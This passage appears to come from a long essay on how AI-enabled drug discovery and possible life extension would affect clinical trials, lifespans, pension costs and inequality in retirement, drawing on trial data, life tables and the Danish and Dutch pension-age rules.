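The contrast between the phases makes sense. AI is good at designing molecules that the body can absorb and tolerate, which helps in Phase I. Phase II depends more on whether researchers chose the right target, and a better molecule does not help much if the target is wrong. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that most AI-enabled programmes used AI to design a molecule, typically for a target that biologists already knew about. Fewer used it to find the target.

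IQVIA found a similar pattern when it compared AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies with other programmes at companies of similar size, which is fairer than a comparison with the whole industry. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI-enabled drugs passed Phase I, substantially more than in the comparison group. In Phase II they did about as well as the others. The sample was small, and success rates across the industry had not changed from the year before.

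The Phase II results are still good news, because they suggest that AI is doing more than delaying the failure of weak drugs. If 75% of drugs passed Phase I and the other success rates stayed the same, about 12 of every 100 would be approved instead of 8. At the rates in the 2024 study, 17 to 20 would be approved. In both cases, companies would have to run more Phase II trials because more drugs would reach that stage.

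Very few AI-discovered drugs have reached the later stages of human trials. Haque and Sai-Palm's *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, presented at the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology, counted 117 drugs in human trials from 63 companies, as reported in IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026). Sixty had completed Phase I, but only eight had completed Phase II. The typical company took 6.5 years from its founding to get its first drug into Phase I, so even the search for drugs was not always quick.

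Other trackers count more than 170 such drugs, partly because there is no agreed definition. AI both found the target and designed the molecule in some cases, but only helped chemists screen candidates in others.

Rentosertib is the best-known drug for which AI both found the target and chose the molecule. Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Those two steps took the company 18 months, compared with the five or six years that Hebenstreit and colleagues give as usual. The company started Phase I trials within 30 months.

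In an early Phase II trial, doctors measured how much air patients could breathe out after a deep breath. After 12 weeks, the amount had risen by an average of 98 millilitres in patients who took rentosertib and fallen by 20 in those who took a placebo. That is promising for a disease in which lungs normally get worse. But the estimate is imprecise, since the average gain could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 186 millilitres, and 12 weeks is a short trial for a chronic illness.

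In July 2026, Insilico registered a Phase III trial in which about 320 patients will each take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. It planned to start at the end of August, so the first patients could not finish before late August 2027. Each patient's treatment will last about two-thirds as long as the 18-month search for the molecule, and the whole trial will take longer than 52 weeks because patients join at different times. Another company, Generate:Biomedicines, began a Phase III trial of an AI-engineered asthma treatment in December 2025.

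Other AI-discovered drugs have failed for the same reasons as conventional ones. In 2020, DSP-1181 became the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials. Designing it took less than a year instead of the usual four and a half, but its developer abandoned it in 2022. A skin treatment from BenevolentAI failed in 2023 because it did not work well enough, and Schrödinger stopped developing a cancer drug in 2025 after it killed two patients. Isomorphic Labs, which grew out of Google DeepMind and builds on AlphaFold, raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 but had not treated a patient by the middle of that year.

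According to IntuitionLabs, no AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval at the end of July 2026. A decision was close, however, according to one industry tracker. People may disagree about which drug is first, because the FDA does not record whether a company used AI to discover a product.

The lack of approvals is only weak evidence about how good AI-discovered drugs are, because few of them entered trials before 2020, and one that entered in 2020 would normally win approval around 2028. But without approvals, nobody yet knows how these drugs perform in Phase III, the most expensive stage.

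### Whether better drugs would need shorter trials

Amodei thinks clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. Doctors need thousands of patients to tell a small benefit from chance, and regulators have to weigh it against side effects. When a drug works very well, the decision is easy. His example is the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which regulators approved in nine months, though he thinks two would have been enough.

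Ruxandra Teslo, who co-founded a project to make clinical trials faster and more common, says that Amodei confuses a drug's chance of success with the time it takes to test it. Testing a good drug takes about as long as testing a bad one, because a company that wants 1,000 patients at ten hospitals still has to recruit them, satisfy the regulators, ship the drug at the right temperature and wait for it to take effect.

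Slow trials can hold back drug development even when drugs are likely to work, as with osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Researchers can test treatments on rats whose ovaries they have removed, and the results predict human responses unusually well. About 84% of Phase III osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 58% for all diseases. Yet only two osteoporosis drugs are in late-stage development. To show that a drug prevents fractures, a company has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, which costs $500 million to $1 billion.

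A reader who replied to Teslo on Asimov Press argued that the drugs in this example are still ordinary. In the reader's view, nobody would need a 15-year cycle of studies if an extremely capable AI had tested a cure on accurate simulations or laboratory-grown organs and every patient became healthy within months.

We can check how much difference a better drug would make. A trial that compares two equal groups needs roughly

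patients per group = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

where p is the share of patients who break a bone without the drug and q is the share who do so with it. The number 7.85 gives a drug that really works an 80% chance of passing the usual statistical test. Suppose 1% of untreated patients break a bone each year, or 3% over a three-year trial. A drug that prevents 30% of fractures needs about 9,600 patients in total, close to the size of real trials. One that prevents 90% needs about 700.

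If the company still enrolled 9,600 patients, it could prove in about three months that the near-perfect drug works, provided the drug takes effect immediately. The reply to Teslo is therefore right that a far more effective drug can have a much smaller or much shorter trial, and this is an important part of the problem.

Safety is harder to prove quickly. If a side effect harms one patient in 1,000, about 3,000 people have to take the drug for a trial to have a 95% chance of including at least one case. In the trial with 700 patients, only 350 take it, so the chance is about 30%. A three-month trial can't reveal a harm that takes five years to appear, however many patients it includes. Regulators could approve a drug early and watch for such harms afterwards, but that would mean accepting more risk, especially with drugs that healthy people take for decades.

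The COVID-19 vaccines also had unusual advantages. Infections were so common that differences between the vaccinated and control groups appeared within months, and governments urgently wanted a vaccine. Fractures, strokes and dementia develop slowly, so companies have to fund longer trials.

Teslo would shorten clinical trials by using surrogate endpoints, which are signs, such as bone density, that change earlier and reliably predict whether patients will get better or worse. Researchers testing an osteoporosis drug would then not have to wait for bones to break. AI could help to find these signs, but Teslo thinks institutions are the bigger obstacle. Researchers spent 12 years trying to get bone density accepted as a surrogate endpoint, largely because the data were scattered among companies and nobody had much reason to pay for work that would also benefit their competitors.

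Early trials could also start sooner. In Australia, an ethics committee approves most of them and the company only has to notify the regulator. In the United States, a company typically has to apply to the FDA as well. People in the industry told Teslo that Australian trials begin about twice as fast. Faster trials could help AI because most of its training data in drug development come from cells and animals, which often respond differently from people. AI needs more patient data from trials to predict Phase II results better.

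Amodei agrees with much of this. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, he said trials would become much faster, "but not infinitely fast". He also worried that AI would discover so many drugs that the approval process would "get jammed up", and he wants the FDA to move faster when a drug's benefits are clear. He is more confident than Teslo that rich countries will adapt, because he thinks a treatment that is clearly the best and makes a lot of money is hard to stop.

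They disagree mainly about whether the rules will change quickly enough once better drugs exist. The FDA cut its review time by almost two-thirds after 1992, which supports Amodei. But trials became longer in the same period, and the 12-year effort over bone density suggests that regulators can be slow even when the science is good.

If the rules change slowly, AI will speed up the treatment of some diseases much more than others. Teslo cites a 2015 study in which blood cancers attracted 112% more private research money than solid tumours. The FDA accepts surrogate endpoints, which can be measured sooner than outcomes such as survival, in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers but only about half for solid tumours. The study also estimated that getting a treatment to market a year sooner raises investment by 7% to 23%. Companies using AI would have the same reason to choose diseases that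 give quick results.

Research on ageing itself is the hardest to speed up, because researchers would have to follow large numbers of people for decades to show that a drug helps them live longer or stay healthy for longer. Amodei accepts that researchers need a quicker way to learn which drugs against ageing work. A reliable surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for those outcomes, would provide one, but researchers would first have to show that people whose measurements improve also live longer or stay healthier.

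## How medical progress would change lifespans and the length of retirement

How much longer people would live depends on whether medicine cures diseases one at a time or slows ageing itself. A complete cure for cancer would add only about three years to the average life in Japan. Slowing ageing could add far more, but researchers have not yet shown that they can do it in people. Most of the extra years would come after 65, so the cost depends on when people retire.

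### Why curing one disease adds few years

A man who survives cancer at 75 may still die of a stroke at 78. Demographers call such diseases competing causes of death. To measure their effect, statisticians remove one disease from a life table, which lists the chance of dying at each age. In the recalculated table, the people that disease would have killed die later of something else. Japan's official life table for 2025, the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *令和７(2025)年簡易生命表の概況*, includes this calculation.

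The gains are small because the risk of death rises so fast with age. For Japanese men it is 1.0% a year at 65, 2.1% at 72 and 4.2% at 79, so it doubles about every seven years. If medicine halved the risk at every age, a man of 72 would face the risk that a man of 65 faces now, and men would live about seven years longer on average. More generally, if a cure prevents a share s of deaths at every age, then

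years gained ≈ 7 × log₂(1 / (1 − s))

where log₂ counts doublings, so log₂(2) is 1 and log₂(4) is 2. The table compares this rule of thumb with the ministry's figures.

| Cause removed | Share of Japanese men who would die of it | Years gained by the rule, men | Official figure, men | Official figure, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 25.4% | 3.0 | 3.07 | 2.66 |
| Heart disease | 13.6% | 1.5 | 1.36 | 1.08 |
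| Stroke | 6.0% | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| All three | 45.0% | 6.0 | 5.84 | 4.77 |

For men, ending all three diseases together would add more than 5.07 years, the sum of the gains from ending each one alone, because a man saved from cancer could no longer die of a heart attack or stroke soon afterwards.

American figures are similar. CDC's *United States Life Tables Eliminating Certain Causes of Death, 1999–2001* (2013) estimates that ending heart disease would add almost four years to life expectancy, and ending cancer more than three.

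As treatment improves, curing a disease completely adds fewer years of life. In 2005, ending the three diseases would have given Japanese men another 8.49 years and women 7.68, according to The Japan Times' *Life spans decrease for first time in six years* (2006). At the time, 56% of men could expect to die of one of them.

About 90% of Japanese men already live to 65, so at least 4.3 of the 5.84 extra years would come after that age. A man of 65 can now expect to live another 19.7 years. Without the three diseases he could expect 24.5, so a pension that started at 65 would have to last about a quarter longer.

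### What slowing ageing would add

Cancer, heart disease, stroke and dementia all become more common with age, so a treatment that slowed ageing would delay them all. The risk of death now doubles every seven years as people age, and with such a treatment it would take longer to double. If Japanese men aged a tenth more slowly from 30 onwards, they would live roughly four to five years longer, more than they would gain from a cure for cancer. If they aged at half the present speed, a man of 80 would have the same risk of death as a man of 55 today, and the average man would live to about 120.

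Ashwin, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing the epidemiological transition as increasing returns to tackling aging-related diseases*, grouped 304 diseases and injuries by the ages at which they do most harm and estimated how much ending each group would raise global life expectancy. Ending those that mainly harm infants would add 3.3 years, ending those that peak in early adulthood would add 0.8 years, and ending those that peak in late adulthood would add 1.2 years. Ending the diseases that keep getting more common with age would add 17.4 years.

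The health gains also grow faster than the progress against these diseases. By 2050, halving them would bring about 2.2 times the gain of cutting them by a quarter, and ending them, a reduction four times as large, would bring 5.9 times the gain. Each advance keeps more people alive into old age, where they benefit from the next one. This is compatible with the shrinking gains in Japan, because curing one disease still leaves people exposed to the others.

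Even if all ageing-related diseases disappeared, global life expectancy would be only a little over 90, because infections and accidents would still kill older people. By the rule of thumb, if ageing didn't slow, medicine would have to cut the risk of death at every age about 900-fold to bring Japanese men to Amodei's 150 years.

The evidence that a drug can slow human ageing is thin. One well-known candidate is metformin, a cheap diabetes drug. *The economic value of targeting aging* (Scott, Ellison and Sinclair, 2021) uses a study of 41,204 older men with diabetes to estimate that life expectancy at birth would rise by 2.9 years if everyone started taking metformin at 75. But that estimate depends on the drug cutting new cases of cancer and cardiovascular disease by about two-thirds after five years, an extraordinarily large effect. The men did not represent the whole population, and a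 large trial to test the idea, TAME, had not yet produced results when the paper was written. If the effect on people without diabetes were a tenth as large, the benefit would shrink to about a tenth.

### Whether lifespans are close to a limit

Jay Olshansky, a professor of public health at the University of Illinois Chicago, argued with several colleagues in 2024 that radical life extension is implausible this century. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) reports their finding that, in the eight countries where people lived longest in 2019, life expectancy had risen much more slowly in recent years than in the 1990s. Maximum lifespan had not changed, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024). Olshansky told TIME that clean water, vaccines and better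 drugs and surgery have done nearly all they can, and that much longer lives would require new treatments that act on ageing itself. His argument is about existing kinds of medicine, so it doesn't rule out the breakthrough that Amodei expects.

Forecasts by year of birth also point to a slowdown. The usual measure of life expectancy assumes that today's death rates never change, so it can differ from how long people born in a given year will actually live. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) uses six methods to forecast the life expectancy of people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries. In the leading country, life expectancy rose by 0.46 years with each successive year of birth between 1900 and 1938. If that had continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. The forecast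 gains for later generations are only 0.22 to 0.29 years, and no generation in the study is forecast to live to 100 on average.

When Andrade and colleagues used these methods to forecast how long people born between 1919 and 1938 would live, several methods were too pessimistic. For the leading country, most of these errors were clearly smaller than the slowdown the methods now predict, but one was nearly 80% as large.

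The slowdown need not mean shorter retirements, because more than half of it comes from deaths before the age of five, which are now so rare in rich countries that preventing more of them would add little to life expectancy. In Switzerland, falling death rates after 60 added 0.11 years of life for each successive birth year in the earlier period, and are forecast to add 0.09 in the later one. At that rate, lower death rates after 60 would give people born in 2000 about five and a half more years of life than people born in 1939. If death rates fell twice as fast as forecast, they would gain nearly 13 years.

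Bonnet and colleagues dispute that lifespans are close to a limit. They examined 450 regions in 13 western European countries from 1992 to 2019. In the region with the highest life expectancy, men were still gaining 96 days a year in the 2010s and women 48. The slowdown was sharpest in regions already behind, and it was closely linked to deaths between 55 and 74. Many people elsewhere in Europe already survive those ages, so those regions could improve a lot without any new discovery.

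The top tenth of regions did less well than the single leader. Their gains in life expectancy fell from 90 to 77 days a year for men between the 1990s and the 2010s, and from 60 to 44 for women. If the later rates continued until 2060, men in these regions would live about eight years longer than in 2023 and women about four and a half.

Another study, *Changing life expectancy in European countries 1990–2021*, found that life expectancy rose more slowly after 2011 in every country it covered except Norway. In many of these countries, death rates from heart disease and cancer fell more slowly, and people's average weight kept rising. This slowdown too looks more like a failure of prevention than a biological limit on lifespan.

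At the other extreme, de Grey (2004), in *Escape Velocity*, argued that a modest success against ageing could lead quickly to much larger ones. Past death rates are not evidence for or against this, because nobody in the data took a drug that slowed ageing. For planning pensions, it seems reasonable to expect another four to eight years of life by 2060 and to treat any larger gain as a possibility that depends on a new kind of treatment.

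### Healthy years and frail years

Ten extra years of life would let many people work longer if those years were healthy, but would mostly add to the cost of care if they were spent in frailty. Recent decades have brought some of both. Life expectancy at 60 in the OECD area has risen by 1.7 years since 2000, and Bassanini and colleagues count 70% of that gain as healthy, which leaves about half a year of added poor health. A 60-year-old can now expect another 23 years, 17.3 of them in good health and 5.7 in poor health.

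Medicine has been somewhat better at keeping ill people alive than at making them healthy. In some OECD countries, the gap between total and healthy life expectancy has widened. Worldwide, Ashwin and colleagues found that the healthy share of life fell from 86.2% in 1990 to 85.3% in 2023.

Curing the diseases of old age could reduce the time people spend in poor health, because many of these diseases disable people before killing them. In the scenario where Ashwin and colleagues remove all of them, healthy life expectancy rises by 20.4 years and total life expectancy by 17.4, so people live longer but spend three fewer years in poor health. Removing any one of the other groups of diseases does not have this effect.

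### Whether healthier people work longer

Gruss, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined the health of recent generations in a chapter of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*, using surveys of about a million people aged 50 and over in 41 countries between 2000 and 2022. On tests of memory, verbal fluency and simple arithmetic, the average 70-year-old in 2022 did as well as the average 53-year-old in 2000. Physical health improved less, but on a broad measure of frailty the average 70-year-old in 2022 still matched the average 56-year-old in 2000.

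Gruss and colleagues then estimated how such improvements affect employment. Healthier people may work more, but work may also keep people healthy, so a simple comparison would mix up the two effects. They therefore looked at people with chronic diseases that their habits and background did not explain, and treated these illnesses as bad luck. They concluded that ten years' worth of cognitive improvement raises the chance that an older person is working or looking for work by about 20 percentage points. Among those with jobs, it adds about six hours to the working week and 30% to earnings.

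These effects are probably too large. A heart attack can end someone's career through exhaustion or pain without harming their memory, but the method attributes the whole effect to whichever measure of health is being studied. If the estimate held at every age, the improvement since 2000 would have raised participation by more than 40 percentage points, yet only 29% of people aged 65 to 69 in the average OECD country have a job. Gruss and colleagues find that better health makes much less difference to people in their 60s and 70s than to those in their 50s. Pension rules, outdated skills and age discrimination can all stop a healthy person from working.

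In the IMF's model of the world economy, healthier ageing adds about 0.4 percentage points a year to global GDP growth between 2025 and 2050. This prevents a little over a quarter of the slowdown, so growth falls by 1.1 points compared with 2016–18 instead of 1.5. After 2050 the contribution drops to about 0.1 points, as the healthier generations retire.

Governments could add to this. The table shows how much three further policies would raise annual growth in the model.

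| Policy | 2025–50 (points a year) | 2025–2100 (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Better prevention, mainly in countries where older workers are less healthy | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Later retirement where people can expect 20 or more years of it | – | 0.1 |
| Closing three-quarters of the employment gap between men and women | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| All three | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Together they would offset almost three-quarters of the loss from ageing until 2050. Later retirement seems to add little because the IMF's model already assumes that people in most countries will retire a month later every year for 60 years, or five years later in total. The OECD's baseline assumes that the rates at which people leave work stay constant. We therefore cannot add the IMF's 0.4 points to the OECD's projection to judge whether healthier ageing would solve the problem. The IMF's model also leaves out AI and the growing cost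 of health care.

### What ten more years of life would cost

Suppose everyone works from 20 to 65 and dies at 85, as in the earlier example. If every generation is the same size, there are 0.44 retirees per worker. With pensions at half the average wage, a pay-as-you-go scheme has to collect 22.2% of wages.

Suppose medicine raises the age at death from 85 to 95. To keep the same ratio of retirement to work, people would have to retire at about 72. They would spend seven of their ten extra years working and three in retirement. Given how many healthy years a 60-year-old can already expect, this looks physically possible for many people even without further improvement in health.

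If they kept retiring at 65 instead, there would be 30 years of retirement for every 45 years of work, or 0.67 retired people per worker. The contribution rate would rise to 33.3%. Workers who used to keep 77.80 of every 100 dollars would keep 66.70, and their wages would have to rise by about 17% to make up for it. An extra percentage point of growth a year would raise them that much in about 15 years. With an extra 0.4 points a year, it would take almost 39.

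During those years, workers would get nothing from the additional growth, because it would all go to paying for longer retirements and keeping pensions at half of wages as wages rise. A country that also used AI to make up for low birth rates would need further growth to do so.

Health care is the largest cost missing from this example. Suppose contributions must also fund care worth 20% of the average wage for each retired person. The outcome depends on whether people who live longer have more illness or the same illness later in life.

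| If death moves from 85 to 95 and people still retire at 65 | Contribution rate before | Contribution rate after | Wage rise needed to protect take-home pay | Years at one extra point of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions only | 22.2% | 33.3% | 17% | 15 |
| With care, same lifetime cost spread over more years | 31.1% | 42.2% | 19% | 18 |
| With care, same cost in every year of retirement | 31.1% | 46.7% | 29% | 26 |

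Longer life adds little to the burden of care if people become ill ten years later, but if they need care throughout the extra decade, the necessary wage rise is 50% larger. Supporters of research on ageing expect the better outcome. *Is Life Extension Today a Faustian Bargain?* argues that delaying ageing could be the most efficient form of prevention this century and save trillions in health costs. But someone who avoids a heart attack at 70 may need years of dementia care at 90, and *Economic effects of healthy ageing* warns that many health interventions are worth their cost but don't save money.

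The example also ignores timing. A drug that arrives in 2037 would lengthen the lives of people who have already retired, and few of them would go back to work. Pension costs would rise first, and later retirement would ease them only as younger generations reached their sixties. Smaller generations of workers would raise the contribution rate further. But people who expected to live to 95 might save more for their own retirement.

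### Pension ages that follow life expectancy

Some countries have laws that raise the pension age automatically as people live longer, so that governments do not have to win the argument again each time. Denmark's formula is

pension age = 60 + life expectancy at 60 + 0.6 − 14.5

rounded to the nearest half-year. The aim is to give people about 14.5 years on a state pension, however long they live, so every extra year of life becomes a year of work. In 2025 the Danish parliament voted to raise the age to 70 from 2040.

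The Netherlands divides the extra years between work and retirement:

increase in pension age = ⅔ × (L − 20.64) − (P − 67)

Here L is the forecast life expectancy at 65 and P is the current pension age. When the result reaches a quarter of a year, the pension age rises by three months. For each extra year of life, people work eight months longer and spend four more months in retirement.

The table applies both principles to the earlier example, starting from retirement at 65 and leaving out health care.

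| Rule when death moves from 85 to 95 | Retirement age | Years of retirement | Retired people per worker | Contribution rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 65 | 30 | 0.67 | 33.3% |
| Dutch (two-thirds of the gain) | 71.7 | 23.3 | 0.45 | 22.6% |
| Danish (all of the gain) | 75 | 20 | 0.36 | 18.2% |

The Dutch rule keeps the balance between work and retirement almost exactly the same. The Danish rule goes further and would let contributions fall, which could help cover the cost of the shortage of young workers.

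Both rules work better when medical progress is slow than when it is rapid. Denmark raises its pension age by at most one year every five years and gives 15 years' notice. If AI helped add ten years to life expectancy within a decade, the Danish pension age would take 50 years to catch up. The Dutch pension age can rise by at most three months a year, so it would need about 27 years. Gradual increases give people the time they need to plan for retirement, but in the meantime the scheme would be paying for unexpected years of life.

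The formulas also count all years of life, healthy or not. If medicine mainly prolonged frailty, the pension age would rise past the age at which many people could still work. Even today, a higher pension age does not keep everyone in a job. According to Gruss and colleagues, people in the typical advanced economy stop working about two and a half years before the official retirement age.

### Whether people would rather have the leisure

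People who could work until 72 may not want to, especially if AI makes them richer. Higher wages increase what people earn from each extra year at work, but also reduce the number of years they need to work to afford the life they want. If wages grew by 1% a year for 40 years, they would be 49% higher. Someone on that wage could earn as much in 30 years as a worker today earns in 45, and could retire at 50 with today's standard of living.

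Few people would go that far, because people compare themselves with their neighbours and get used to higher incomes. But the fall in OECD working hours since 2005 suggests that they do take some of the gains as free time. Healthier ageing makes longer careers possible, but it also makes retirement more attractive. In the model that Scott and colleagues use, people who expect better health in later life plan to spend more and have more leisure then, because they will enjoy both more.

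People can choose more leisure without straining the public finances if they pay for it themselves. A pension scheme can let anyone retire early if it cuts their annual pension enough to cover the extra years. But if the scheme pays a full pension at 65 to people who now live to 95, workers pay for leisure that other people chose.

A longer life is worth a great deal even when it adds nothing to GDP. Scott and colleagues measured that value by how much people would pay to live longer. Economists infer this partly from the extra wages people demand for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 workers each want $1,150 more to accept a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, together they value preventing one death at $11.5 million. Scott and colleagues use this figure as the average for American adults under 65.

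On that basis, a 60-year-old American would pay about $258,000 for an extra year of life with health declining as it does now, and about $537,000 for an extra year of good health without living any longer. Slowing ageing enough to add a year of life, which would also improve health, would be worth about $379,000. Across the whole population, including people not yet born, slower ageing would be worth $38 trillion if it added one year of life and $367 trillion if it added ten. Spread over time, the ten-year gain equals about a third of American GDP every year.

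These sums far exceed the cost of the pensions, so longer lives are worth the expense. But most of the value is the pleasure of being alive and well, which a government cannot tax. To fund the pensions, people would have to work for part of the extra time, save more beforehand or pay higher taxes.

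## Who would get the longer lives

A single retirement age applies to people with very different lifespans. In the United States and Denmark, men with the highest incomes already live about ten years longer than men with the lowest. If new treatments reach better-off people first, the gap will grow. A retirement age that rises with average life expectancy would then shorten retirement for people who had gained little extra life.

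### How much lifespans differ now

*The Association Between Income and Life Expectancy in the United States, 2001-2014* (Chetty, Stepner and colleagues, 2016) was the first large measurement. It used American tax and death records for 1999–2014 to estimate how long 40-year-olds at each income level would live if death rates stayed the same. Men in the richest 1% could expect to live to 87.3 and men in the poorest 1% to 72.7, a gap of 14.6 years. For women the gap was 10.1 years. Life expectancy rose with income all the way up the scale, but by less for each extra dollar. A rise from $14,000 to $20,000 a year went with slightly under a year of extra life, and so did a rise from $224,000 to nearly $2 million.

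The gap was also growing. Between 2001 and 2014, life expectancy rose by 2.3 years for men and 2.9 years for women in the top 5% by income. In the bottom 5% it rose by about four months for men and two weeks for women.

Newer figures from the Social Security Administration (2025) compare workers by career earnings. Among men born in 1930, the highest-earning fifth could expect to live 8.4 years longer after age 62 than the lowest-earning fifth. For men born in 1960, the gap is 10.3 years. For women, it grew from 4.6 to 6.4 years. Munnell points out in *This Trend Has Important Implications for Social Security’s Full Retirement Age* that these figures understate the gap because they leave out people on disability benefits and anyone who died before 62. *The Growing Gap in Life Expectancy by Income* (Congressional Research Service, 2017) gives an earlier, bleaker estimate, in which the lowest-earning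 men born in 1960 live no longer than those born in 1930, while the highest earners gain more than seven years.

Europe has large gaps in life expectancy too. Across 25 OECD countries, most of them European, highly educated men of 25 can expect to live 8.2 years longer than men of the same age with little education, and the gap for women is 5.2 years, according to *Educational inequalities in longevity among OECD countries around 2016*. Duarte, Jensen and Maurer (2025), in *Life Expectancy, Retirement Age, and Pension Wealth*, cite a gap of 10.9 years between the top and bottom quarters of Danish men by income in 2023. In Germany, the gap between men in the richest and poorest areas grew from 5.7 years in 2003–05 to 7.2 years in 2020–22, according to *The life expectancy gap*.

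Differences between countries can be even larger. The gap is about eight years within Europe, according to Portugal Global's *EC and OECD report shows need to further promote healthy ageing*. The United Nations puts life expectancy in 2023 at about 85 in Japan and less than 55 in Nigeria.

Such gaps can also shrink. *Ten Americas*, which divides Americans by race and place, shows that life expectancy rose by 3.4 and 3.7 years in two groups of Black Americans between 2000 and 2010. It rose by only half a year among White people in poor counties of Appalachia and the lower Mississippi valley, whose life expectancy had been well above that of both groups in 2000.

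### Why richer people live longer

Nobody has worked out precisely how much of the gap comes from medical care, smoking, work or income, because the same people tend to be worse off in all of them. A roofer on a low wage may smoke, do dangerous work and put off seeing a doctor.

Access to ordinary medical care seems to explain less of the gap in life expectancy between rich and poor than one might expect. Denmark and Sweden offer public health care to nearly everyone, yet Denmark's gap is as wide as America's by some measures, and *The rising income gradient in life expectancy in Sweden over six decades* shows that Sweden's has grown since the 1960s. In the United States, life expectancy among the poorest quarter differs by about 4.5 years between areas. Chetty and colleagues found that poor people lived less long where more of them smoked, with a correlation of −0.69, so smoking could statistically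 account for about half the variation between areas. They found no significant link between poor people's life expectancy and measures of access to medical care, such as the share of people without insurance.

This evidence compares poor people in different places, so it does not directly explain why rich people outlive them. Smoking may also be a proxy for other disadvantages. But the causes of death suggest that habits matter. According to the OECD, heart disease, strokes and cancer account for half of the difference in death rates between prime-age men with high and low levels of education, and accidents, suicide and other external causes account for another fifth. People with less education smoke more, eat less healthily and are more often obese.

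Life expectancy also varies with occupation and country. Duarte and colleagues cite Dutch research in which men of 65 who had worked in transport could expect to live another 14.7 years, compared with 18.3 for teachers. Some of this difference must come from education and pay. Brown University's *Even the richest Americans face shorter lifespans than their European counterparts* (2025) describes a comparison of more than 73,000 adults, in which Americans died earlier than Europeans at every level of wealth. In some cases the richest Americans survived only as well as the poorest people in Germany, France and the Netherlands.

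Illness also makes people poor. Chetty and colleagues reduced the effect of this on their results by using people's income from two years earlier, but someone with a long illness may have lost income well before that.

All this concerns medicine that most people in rich countries can already get, but new treatments may spread less evenly. In Sweden, the longest-living groups gained more years than their higher incomes alone would predict, and better medical technology is one possible reason.

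### Who loses when the pension age rises

Suppose two people can draw a pension from 65, and one dies at 75 and the other at 90. If the pension age rises to 68, both lose three years of retirement, which is 30% of the first person's ten years and 12% of the second person's 25.

The difference is smaller where people can take a reduced pension early. Americans can claim Social Security at 62 for 70% of the full amount, or wait until 70 for 124%. *Raising Social Security's Retirement Age Would Cut Benefits for All New Retirees*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, finds that a higher retirement age reduces average lifetime benefits by about the same percentage at every claiming age. Raising the age from 67 to 69 would cut yearly benefits by about 13%, according to the Congressional Budget Office analysis in ThinkAdvisor's *What Raising Retirement Age to 69 Would Do to Social Security*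 (2024). The cut would still be harder on people with no other income, and anyone who kept working to avoid it would lose years of retirement, as in the first example.

Linking the pension age to average life expectancy creates a second problem when the average rises mainly because the rich are living longer. Life expectancy at 62 rose by an average of 2.8 years between American men born in 1930 and those born in 1960, but by 1.7 years for the lowest-earning fifth and 3.6 years for the highest. The table shows how the Dutch and Danish principles would have changed these men's retirements, starting from a pension age of 62. It subtracts the rise in the pension age from their life expectancy at 62, which slightly overstates the loss because some men die before reaching the new pension age.

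| | Years of retirement, lowest-earning fifth | Years of retirement, highest-earning fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Born 1930, pension from 62 | 13.6 | 22.0 |
| Born 1960, same pension age | 15.3 | 25.6 |
| Born 1960, age rises by two-thirds of the average gain (Dutch) | 13.4 | 23.7 |
| Born 1960, age rises by the whole average gain (Danish) | 12.5 | 22.8 |

Under the Danish principle, the poorest men would live 1.7 years longer than their fathers' generation but have 1.1 fewer years of retirement. Under the Dutch principle, the length of their retirement would stay almost the same as their fathers'.

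Unequal lifespans also undo much of the help that pension formulas give to low earners. The National Academies' *Policy Responses to an Aging Population* estimated that the highest-earning fifth of American men born in 1960 would collect about 2.4 times as much from Social Security over their lives as the lowest-earning fifth. Duarte and colleagues cite a study that found the German system regressive once differences in lifespan are counted. Denmark's public pension is meant to favour the poor, but middle-class men get 26% more from it over a lifetime, net of contributions, than the least affluent.

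### Ways to protect people who die earlier

One American proposal, by the economist Wendell Primus, would raise the retirement age to 70 for the top fifth of people by career earnings, raise it by less for the next fifth and leave it unchanged for everyone else. The Social Security Administration estimates that this would save 0.55% of taxable payroll (the total wages on which people pay contributions), or 16% of Social Security's 75-year shortfall. The plan also includes a benefit from age 58 for people who are too ill for their work but do not qualify for ordinary disability insurance. The benefit would cost 0.10% of payroll, less than a fifth of what the higher retirement age would save.

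Munnell likes the idea but asks when people would learn their retirement age. If they learned it at 50, they would still have time to plan, but their later earnings might put them in a different group. High earnings are also an imperfect guide to health, so a surgeon with Parkinson's disease would still face the higher retirement age.

Other countries let people retire early after a long career, on the theory that those who started work young have had harder jobs and will die sooner. But the policy often helps people it wasn't meant for. Among American men aged 62, 80% of the wealthiest fifth had worked for at least 35 years, compared with only 46% of the poorest fifth, according to figures cited by the National Academies. Poor health and unemployment had cut many poorer men's careers short. Evidence from Germany suggests a similar pattern.

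Testing people's ability to work is more precise. Denmark's senior pension is open to people who are within six years of the pension age, have worked for 20 to 25 years, and can work no more than 15 hours a week in their most recent job, according to Life in Denmark's *Senior Pension*. Applicants do not have to show that no other job would suit them. But tests cost money and deter some people who qualify. Duarte and colleagues suggest making the tests less strict as people approach the normal pension age, when a wrong decision does little harm.

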